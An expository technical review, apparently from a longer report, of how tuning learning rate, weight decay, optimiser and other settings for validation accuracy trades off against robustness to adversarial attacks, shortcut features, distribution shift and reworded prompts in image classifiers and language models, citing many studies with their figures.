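Someone tuning for clean accuracy would choose a learning rate near 0.1, which is close to the best choice against the query attack and among the worst against the transfer attack.

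Zimmer and Karame report that lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and that higher ones improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 points. Both of these gains were in an ensemble of three networks trained on separate parts of the data. Robust accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 2% at a learning rate of 0.2 to 66% at 0.001, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. Under the query attack, robust accuracy rose from 20% at 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1, and clean accuracy rose from 75% to 92%.

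Lowering the learning rate was a much worse trade-off on ImageNet. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered robust accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

### A noisy peak in the weight-decay results

The weight-decay results for single networks show a similar conflict between clean accuracy and transfer robustness. Every setting with 95% clean accuracy had 0% robust accuracy under the transfer attack. A much weaker decay of 0.000004 gave 87% clean accuracy and 41% robust accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 27% with half that decay and 18% with twice that decay.

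With 1,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 41% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images can't easily explain such large differences. Variation between training runs might, but the published averages don't include a measure of spread. Because 41% is the highest of many scores, retraining at that setting would probably give a lower figure. The average of 23% across the six weakest weight decays is a safer estimate of the gain.

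Under the query attack, weight decay had little consistent effect on a single network's robust accuracy, which stayed between 23% and 34% for every decay from 0.000001 to 0.004 and fell to 16% at stronger settings. The claim that stronger decay helps against query attacks fits the results for ensembles trained on separate data better than those for a single network.

### Robustness or difference from the attacker's models

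All ten substitute networks used default training settings. The attack may therefore fail on a target trained with unusual settings because the target differs from the substitutes, even if other small changes to the input would still make it misclassify.

Several results support this explanation. Zimmer and Karame compared the input gradients of a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of networks trained at other rates. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was around 0.25 at high rates and approached 0 at low rates, so a perturbation designed for the first network would be less effective against the others. Robust accuracy under the transfer attack also rose at the opposite extreme of weight decay, reaching 11% at 0.01, although that setting is supposed to make a network smoother and easier to attack by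 transfer.

Their theory also depends on this difference. They derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack transfers, and the target's contribution to it is

ξ / (L − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε²).

Here ξ is the target's average clean loss, L is its lowest loss on a wrong label, B is the largest gradient, S is the greatest similarity between the two networks' gradients, and σ is the target's curvature. They argue that a less smooth target lowers the limit. But in the formula, a larger σ shrinks the denominator and raises the limit, so any benefit must come from a lower S.

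An attacker could respond by training substitutes at low learning rates. The experiments used only default substitutes, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain.

The query results don't measure worst-case robustness either. At the default learning rate, the transfer attack fooled the network on practically every image, while the query attack failed on 26%. Nearly all of those images must have had a harmful change within the budget, but the query attack didn't find it in 500 queries. Carlini and colleagues list this as a warning sign of a weak attack. A higher learning rate may therefore make harmful changes harder to find without removing them.

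### Searching for protection against both

Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that would resist both attacks. They tried 100 configurations using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. They sought high clean accuracy and a high value for the lower of the two robust accuracies. From the configurations on the Pareto front, where no other candidate was better on both goals, they picked one that lost no more than about five points of clean accuracy.

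For a single network, the chosen configuration had 87% clean accuracy, 51% robust accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. The earlier one-at-a-time experiments averaged 92%, 8% and 28%. Tuning raised robust accuracy by 43 points against transfer attacks but by only two against query attacks. Adversarial training reached 86%, 69% and 68%. It was much more robust to both attacks with almost the same clean accuracy, but it required much more computation.

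The search selected a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, despite the advice to lower it. It also selected a weight decay about 24 times weaker than the default and a batch size (the number of images per training step) eight times larger. Earlier work that Zimmer and Karame cite links smoothness to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, and to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The selected settings made the product about 18 times smaller than under the defaults, and the ratio about 6 times smaller. Whether a learning rate is high or low therefore depends on the other settings.

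### Large learning rates and shortcut features

High learning rates look better when the risk is that a shortcut feature will stop predicting the label. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on datasets with built-in shortcuts. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label in 97.5% of training images. In another, the network had to recognise a dim digit beside a bright one that usually matched it. A third paired photographs of objects with digits.

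The table shows the networks' lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tried, measured on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Accuracy was generally higher at higher learning rates. For the celebrity photographs, the table gives accuracy on the subgroup where the network did worst.

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
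| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Bright and dim digits | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Objects paired with digits | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Celebrity photographs | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Their explanation is that early in training, a network has learned the shortcut but little else, so it is right on images that fit the shortcut and wrong on the few that don't. A large learning rate makes the scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in both its right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones come to dominate the loss.

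For example, suppose there are two classes, 97.5% of images fit the shortcut, and the correct class scores 1 higher than the other class on those images and 1 lower on the exceptions. The exceptions then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If every score becomes five times larger, they contribute 95%, and training pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut. In the experiments, networks in which the exceptions reached a larger share of the loss were more accurate without the shortcut, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

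Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates also improved ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, up to the point where training broke down. On shortcut data, however, their advantage may barely show in ordinary validation accuracy. If ResNet-18 classified every coloured digit with the usual colour correctly, accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% with random colours would correspond to about 99.1% and 99.8% on held-out images that resemble the training data. The better network would still be ahead, but by less than one point instead of 23.

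The networks also became more compressible, meaning they kept more of their accuracy after losing some neurons or filters. On the coloured digits, ResNet-18 kept between 25% and 77% of its accuracy, depending on the learning rate, when averaged over cuts of 10% to 90%. The activity in its last hidden layer also became more concentrated in a few neurons. Greater concentration inside a network therefore accompanied better robustness to a change in its inputs, the opposite of what the suspicion about tuning implies.

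Barsbey and colleagues describe large learning rates as unique in consistently combining these benefits, but other settings came close. In a separate comparison using ResNet-18, the best penalty on squared weights reached 89.7% on the coloured digits, 47.1% on the objects and 97.1% on the bright and dim digits, while the best learning rate reached 92.2%, 47.5% and 96.4%. Combining a high learning rate with the penalty did better than either alone on all three datasets.

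### SGD and adaptive optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can move as quickly as those with large ones.

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that networks trained with SGD and with adaptive optimisers differ only slightly in clean accuracy, but much more in robustness to perturbed inputs, where SGD does better. Tuning for clean accuracy could therefore select the less robust optimiser for a negligible gain. The paper proposes that this happens because adaptive optimisers can make a network sensitive to frequencies (the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image) that contribute little to clean accuracy.

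A linear example shows how this can happen. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof about logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Among the weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1, gradient descent tends towards the direction of those with the smallest L2 norm, and Adam towards the direction of those with the smallest L∞ norm. Suppose each input has one strong pattern of size 1 and 100 faint patterns of size 0.05, all with the sign of the label. Gradient descent gives each faint pattern a twentieth of the strong pattern's weight, while Adam gives all 101 patterns equal weight. Both classifiers are right on every clean input, but they differ in the smallest change that reverses their answers.

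| Norm of the change | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.25 | 6.00 |
| L2 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Adam's even weights are more vulnerable to small changes across the whole input but far more robust to an attacker who can make only a limited total change. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also finds SGD more robust than adaptive methods to L2 and L∞ attacks, in a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017. Adaptive methods also generalise worse on clean data in that problem, so tuning for clean accuracy would also lead to SGD.

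Adam can do better when the simplest feature is not enough. Vasudeva and colleagues analysed small networks on data with two useful features, x₁ and x₂. One class forms a single cluster, and the other forms two clusters on either side of the x₁ axis. Gradient descent learns to use x₁ alone, while a simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns to use both.

With one set of values they used, cluster centres at (−0.375, 0) and (0.225, ±0.3) and a standard deviation of 0.1, a classifier that only checks whether x₁ is positive makes errors on about 0.6% of inputs. One that checks whether 3x₁ + |x₂| is positive makes errors on about 0.07%. However, x₂ cannot substitute for x₁. If x₁ is missing and replaced with zero, 3x₁ + |x₂| is almost always positive, so the classifier gives the same answer for nearly every input and does no better than chance.

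Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimisers on six datasets with shortcut features, including photographs of birds, celebrity faces and online comments. Adam did better than SGD on all six, but they say they don't recommend one optimiser for every case. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work by their group in which the choice of optimiser had little effect on robustness. That work concerned transfer attacks, so it doesn't rule out larger differences under other perturbations.

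### Selecting filters that withstand corruption

A network's earliest filters may already respond very differently to clean images and to images corrupted by blur, fog or similar damage. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much corruption changed each filter's output. They then kept only the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage filters in a trained ResNet-18 and fitted a new final layer on clean images. Networks with the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption.

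Their method applies this finding early in training:

1. Compare the first stage's outputs on clean and corrupted copies of the same images at several points in the first epochs, and remember the most stable set of filters.
2. Keep the most stable half of that set.
3. Replace the other half with rearranged copies of the filters that were kept, for example by flipping them.
4. Continue with ordinary training.

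The selection uses the corrupted images, but the network doesn't train on them. Someone tuning on clean data alone couldn't make this selection and might also reject the result. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and the mean corruption error averaged over four sets of corrupted images (lower is better).

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | Corruption error, before → after |
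|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% → 71.6% | 86.3% → 85.8% |
| VGG19 | 73.9% → 75.9% | 82.8% → 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 78.1% → 75.3% |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.3% → 76.3% | 73.6% → 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 84.0% → 82.9% | 55.8% → 53.5% |

Corruption error fell for all five networks, but clean accuracy fell by one to two points for three of them. Yang and colleagues suggest that filters that are stable under corruption may suppress features that help on clean images. The benefits were less consistent on photographs of real fog, night, rain and snow. For six networks that label each pixel of a street scene, the average score changed by between −0.3 and +3.8 points.

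### Why no direction is safe for every perturbation

No single change to the learning rate, weight decay or optimiser protects against every perturbation. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy under transfer attacks from 31% to zero. In other experiments, high rates improved accuracy by as much as 23 percentage points when a digit's colour stopped predicting its label. High rates also gave better clean accuracy in both sets of experiments, so ordinary tuning would have reduced robustness to the attacks but improved robustness to the colour change. Replacing SGD with Adam similarly improves results on shortcut datasets but increases sensitivity to small changes spread across the input.

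These comparisons come from different training procedures, so they don't establish which learning rate balances the risks. To find one, a practitioner would have to test candidate settings on the perturbations expected in use and against transfer attacks, including attacks crafted on substitute models trained with the same settings as the target.

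## Validation accuracy and reliance on shortcut features

A shortcut feature usually predicts the label as well in the validation data as in the training data, so a model that relies on one can get the best validation score and still fail in use. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, because in many experiments the models with the best validation accuracy also did best on new kinds of data.

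### How a shortcut wins on average accuracy

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The table shows two hypothetical models, one that relies mainly on the background and one that relies on the bird.

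| Images | Share of the data | Background model | Bird model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 95% | 98% right | 92% right |
| Background does not match | 5% | 20% right | 92% right |
| All images | 100% | 94.1% right | 92.0% right |

The background model has higher average accuracy on a validation set with the same mixture, so tuning for that accuracy selects it. Its 6-point advantage on the common images adds 5.7 points to its average, while its 72-point deficit on the rare ones subtracts only 3.6. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 20% for the background model and 92% for the bird model.

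A bigger validation set makes selecting the background model more likely. If the two models make independent errors within each group, the background model scores higher on about 97% of validation sets of 1,000 images and on almost all sets of 10,000. It also has the higher held-out log-likelihood, −0.22 against −0.28 for the bird model, if each model always gives its answer a probability equal to its average accuracy.

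### A penalty that moves weight onto the shortcut

Tuning a penalty can increase reliance on a shortcut even when the true rule doesn't use it. Suppose an outcome depends only on a core feature, with weight 1, and a shortcut feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature. Both features have variance 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, linear regression gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives them 0.725 and 0.225, because it spreads weight across correlated features. The shortcut's weight grows until λ reaches about 0.44.

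At λ = 0.1, the squared error due to the wrong weights is 0.015 while the correlation holds, but rises to 0.126 if the two features become independent. Spreading the weight more evenly makes the model more fragile here because the second feature isn't a reliable substitute for the first.

With limited data, some penalty usually improves the validation score, so tuning usually leaves some reliance on the shortcut feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that, with many more examples than features, the penalty with the lowest test loss falls in a range where the model relies on the shortcut and does so more as the penalty increases. The paper also notes that learning the shortcut can lower the test loss on data like the training data, but not on data where the core and shortcut features are independent.

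### Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the selection metric matters on four datasets: Waterbirds, celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. For each training method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each one five times.

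Some of the methods reweight the data by drawing examples from rare classes or groups more often. Others subsample it, discarding examples until all classes or groups are the same size. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one on data that repeat the examples the first model misclassified. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

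| Training method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy beat every specialised method with settings chosen by average accuracy. The selection metric therefore mattered more than the training method on these datasets, which is strong evidence that the settings with the best average accuracy can be fragile when a shortcut is present.

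The best settings for reweighting groups had small learning rates, high weight decay and few epochs. On all four datasets, the best run used the lowest learning rate tested, 0.00001. On Waterbirds, it also used the highest weight decay and stopped after 3 of 360 epochs. The best run of ordinary training on Waterbirds stopped after about 257. Barsbey and colleagues found that high learning rates work better against shortcuts, but they didn't reweight groups.

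Reweighting needs regularisation or early stopping because a network that can fit every training example can bring the loss on each one close to zero, whatever its weight. For logistic regression on linearly separable data, training without regularisation leads to the same classifier whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling removes examples, so it can change the classifier even without regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group reweighting and by 1.5 points with group subsampling.

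### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Increasing model size can also raise average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on the celebrity photographs, with reweighted groups. Average test error fell as the networks grew, but worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network to over 60% for networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted the training data perfectly had at least 42.4%. Stronger regularisation lowered worst-group error and raised average error in large models, but had little effect on either in small models.

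They attribute this to the number of examples a model has to memorise. In one of their simulations, the shortcut matched the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, while the average of the noisy core features gave the right label only 84% of the time. A model that has to fit every example must memorise about 480 exceptions if it uses the core features, but only 300 if it uses the shortcut. If the shortcut matched half the labels, a model using it would have to memorise 1,500. In line with this explanation, larger models no longer had higher worst-group error when the groups were equal in size, or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

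These results come from reweighted training. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so a smaller network alone would not have solved the problem.

### When worst-group scores are unreliable

Selecting settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation data, which is easy to overlook when comparing methods that train without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. Someone without such labels may be unable to match the resulting scores.

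Small groups also make the score noisy. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, and an accuracy of 80% measured on that many validation images has a standard error of 5.3 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a more extreme case with only two minority examples for validation. If each of 50 settings gives a model that is right on 30% of such examples, and the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one model gets both examples right is over 99%. The search would then pick a model whose perfect minority score was due to luck.

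*ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning for worst-group loss with tuning for total loss. Tuning for worst-group loss lowered that loss with 26,000 training points per run, but it was unreliable with 260 and sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss. The paper therefore recommends tuning for the target metric when validation data are plentiful and for total loss when they are scarce. Total loss is less noisy, but tuning for it can still favour a model that relies on a shortcut, as in the Waterbirds example.

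### Evidence that validation accuracy carries over

The strongest evidence for ordinary tuning comes from tests on distribution shifts, in which the test data come from a different source than the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its accuracy on held-out data from the original source. For many shifts, the points fell close to a line after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy to the z-score at that percentile of a normal distribution, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

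The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Test data under shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | newly collected photographs of the same classes | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the original test photographs with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | the original test photographs with changed brightness | 0.940 |
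| CIFAR-10 | the original test photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, regularisation and optimiser settings all stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on newly collected photographs, with an R² of 0.99. Changing the training length or the amount of training data did not affect the line either. For a shift like this, the setting with the best validation accuracy is also close to the best for the shifted data.

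*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares, on seven datasets, methods designed to work on new data sources, and finds that carefully implemented ordinary training does as well as the best of them. It also argues that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to select a model.

### Effective robustness

A trend line like these makes it possible to calculate effective robustness, which compares a model with others that have the same clean accuracy:

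effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift that the trend predicts from validation accuracy.

Suppose the trend multiplies the probit value by 0.7. A model with 84.1% validation accuracy has a probit value of 1, so the trend predicts a value of 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy, under shift. If the model reaches 80%, its effective robustness is 4.2 points. A second model with 97.7% validation accuracy and 91.9% under shift has an effective robustness of zero, although it is more accurate than the first model on both kinds of data.

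Changing hyperparameters improved accuracy under many shifts but left effective robustness near zero, while pretraining on other data sometimes raised it. When Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images without further training, the networks deviated from the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the weight decay used to fine-tune pretrained networks also affected the relationship, so the finding about hyperparameters has exceptions.

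### Why a line appears and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which each class is a normally distributed cloud of points. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction that doesn't depend on the models. With many features, this direction is almost perpendicular to any given classifier's weights, so the movement barely affects any classifier. With 10,000 features, the cosine between the direction and the weights is typically about 0.01. The rescaling affects all classifiers in the same way. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features.

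The line can disappear if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models, so these results don't apply to worst-case perturbations. A reversed shortcut also violates the theory's assumption, because it changes the data along a direction the models learned to use in training.

Noise can weaken the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and perturbed images by changing how the features vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They found no precise linear relationship for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

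Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) partly agreed in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. For some pairs, accuracy on the shifted data clearly tended to rise with validation accuracy. For others, models with nearly the same validation accuracy differed widely under shift, all models failed under shift, or the two accuracies were unrelated. They never saw a downward trend, and concluded that maximising validation accuracy was still a good strategy.

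### Models missing from the comparison

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed downward trends because of the models they compared. In the Waterbirds example, a study that kept only models within one point of the best validation accuracy would discard the bird model, at 92.0% against 94.1%, and would miss its much better performance on mismatched images. The near-optimal set with the same margin would also exclude it.

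They tested this idea on Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks. They retrained each network's last layer from ten random starts and recorded the results after each of ten epochs. For nearly every network, longer training tended to raise validation accuracy slightly and lower accuracy on the new hospital. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only models trained for ten epochs, the downward trends vanished and the points formed a vertical line, the pattern Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this kind of data.

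The trend was clearer among models trained with an added penalty that made them rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, and for some networks, accuracy on data from the new hospital first rose with validation accuracy and then fell. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets using standard training methods. On Waterbirds, the epoch with the highest validation accuracy often did not have the highest accuracy under shift.

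Their criticism also applies to studies that tune every method for validation accuracy before comparing them. In one benchmark they cite, every method had 98–99% validation accuracy after tuning, and its creators reported no correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy under shift. A trade-off would have been nearly impossible to detect in such a narrow range. Wenzel and colleagues preselected four combinations of learning rate and training length that included the best performers for each architecture, which may also have narrowed their range.

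Teney and colleagues show that downward trends exist in real data, but they say it is hard to estimate how common they are. On Camelyon17, the ordinary models differed little in validation accuracy, and the clearest evidence comes from linear classifiers trained with an unusual penalty. These results justify checking for a trade-off, but not assuming one exists.

### What decides between the patterns

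Whether validation accuracy ranks models correctly after a shift depends on how much the shift weakens the shortcut. In the Waterbirds example, the two models have equal accuracy when 7.7% of images have mismatched backgrounds. If 6% of the images in use are mismatched, the background model is still better, so validation accuracy ranks the models correctly. If 20% are mismatched, the background model gets 82.4% right and the bird model 92%, so validation accuracy ranks them in the wrong order.

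In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper by members of the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words: the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become sufficiently weak. The 2025 paper finds that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, and concludes that those benchmarks are poor tests of robustness to shortcuts. The positive results remain valid for someone who expects a mild shift like those in the benchmarks.

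*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can also be enough to turn the correlation negative. More training data didn't remove the problem and sometimes made it worse.

Accuracy under shift can also rise with validation accuracy overall while falling on part of the test data. Suppose two models have validation accuracies of 80% and 90%. Under shift, the second model is less accurate than the first on 77% of the examples (73% against 75%) but more accurate on the rest (80% against 50%). Its overall accuracy under shift is then 74.6%, compared with 69.3% for the first.

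Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched existing benchmarks for such subsets, using up to 4,200 models per dataset (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 across all images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (about 77%). For wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 (about 16%). In a dataset of drawings and photographs of objects, only about 6% of the examples formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

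The search picked the examples that made the correlation as low as possible, so some negative values were expected. But the final correlations came from models that the search hadn't used, and the chest X-ray result still held when those models had different architectures. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. Wrong labels could contribute to a negative correlation, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. But the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, which is evidence against this explanation.

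The mixture of fine-tuning examples also matters for models that process both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) varied the share of fine-tuning examples in which a shortcut misleads the model. As the share rose, two models became more accurate on new examples with misleading shortcuts and less accurate on ordinary ones. Tuning this share for accuracy on ordinary images would therefore lead to a low value.

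Testing on data from other sources can show which pattern applies. In experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, validation accuracy predicted accuracy under shift better than any other measure they tested that used only the original data source. Accuracy on additional shifted datasets was an even better predictor, and it added information that validation accuracy lacked.

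## Held-out loss, task scores and reworded prompts in language models

When a user words a question differently from the questions developers used for tuning, a language model's answer often changes when it should stay the same. Whether tuning makes this worse is less clear for language models than for image classifiers, because few experiments have varied a language model's training settings and then tested it on altered prompts.

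### What developers tune at each stage

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual metric is held-out loss, the negative log-likelihood per token on held-out text. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the work it will do, such as instructions paired with good responses. At this stage they choose settings by task scores, such as the share of exam questions the model answers correctly.

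Held-out loss and task scores reveal little about how a language model handles reworded prompts. Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a question with a one-token answer, and a change of format lowers the probability of that answer from 0.9 to 0.1. The model will usually get the question wrong, but the average loss over the document rises by only about 0.002 nats per token. Task scores count the wrong answer, but benchmarks usually include each question in only one form.

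Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices. The rank sets the size of these matrices, and a setting called alpha scales their effect. *PLoRA* (2025) changed one setting at a time and found accuracy differences of up to 14.2% for the learning rate, 13.1% for the rank, 11.3% for the batch size and 5.9% for alpha. The best settings differed across tasks and base models, so developers have good reason to tune them.

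### How much small changes to a prompt cost

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in standard benchmarks in four ways:

- Word-level changes: typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces, or missing short words such as "the".
- Padding: spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
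- Paraphrase: a new wording, written by the language model GPT-4o.

A language model checked samples of every change, and three experts also checked the changes most likely to alter the meaning. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases they judged.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group.

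| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

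Word-level changes lowered every model's score by six to ten points. Padding lowered scores by between under one point and over 21, and the drop didn't shrink steadily with model size. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. They may have been easy because a language model wrote them and made the wording more standard, so human rewording could be harder. All the figures are somewhat too high, because taking the worst of several changes reflects chance as well as real weakness. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

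Reasoning step by step made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not much more robust. Three word-level changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it. Combining changes did much more harm than making one. Some pairs of changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45%.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, wording accounts for none of the variation when the model gets the same 60% of questions right however they are worded, and all of it when the model gets every question right in 60% of its versions. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers ran each version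 only once, so any randomness in a model's output counts as an effect of wording.

A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes in ranking were small. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original. The average correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks. A developer who compares models in one format may therefore pick a model that would not rank first in another. The same could happen in tuning, when the developer compares versions of one model trained under different settings, although those versions might react to formatting in similar ways.

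### Dropout in pretraining

Dropout is one of the few ordinary hyperparameters that researchers have varied in pretraining. It raises some measures of redundancy, so a model tuned to use no dropout might have fewer ways to reach the same answer. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested dropout in models that see each training text only once, as large language models usually do. They trained BERT-base, which fills in masked words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and in some runs applied dropout only for the first 35% of training.

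The models without dropout had the lowest held-out loss, so tuning for held-out loss would set the dropout rate to zero. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After fine-tuning, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage, but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than not using it at all. Dropout mainly prevents overfitting, which is unlikely when a model sees each text only once.

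Liu and colleagues edited facts in BERT to study how the models store knowledge. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, for example by giving one country another's capital, and tried to make the model produce the new answers under several phrasings. If a model stores several independent copies of a fact, an edit has to change all of them, so it should fail more often. One editing method, MEND, succeeded more often in models without dropout once they had trained for long enough, but a second, ReFT, showed no significant difference.

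This is weak evidence that dropout creates several routes to the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that multiple copies of the knowledge explain the MEND result, but they didn't count copies directly. MEND might also work better on models trained without dropout for another reason, such as their lower loss.

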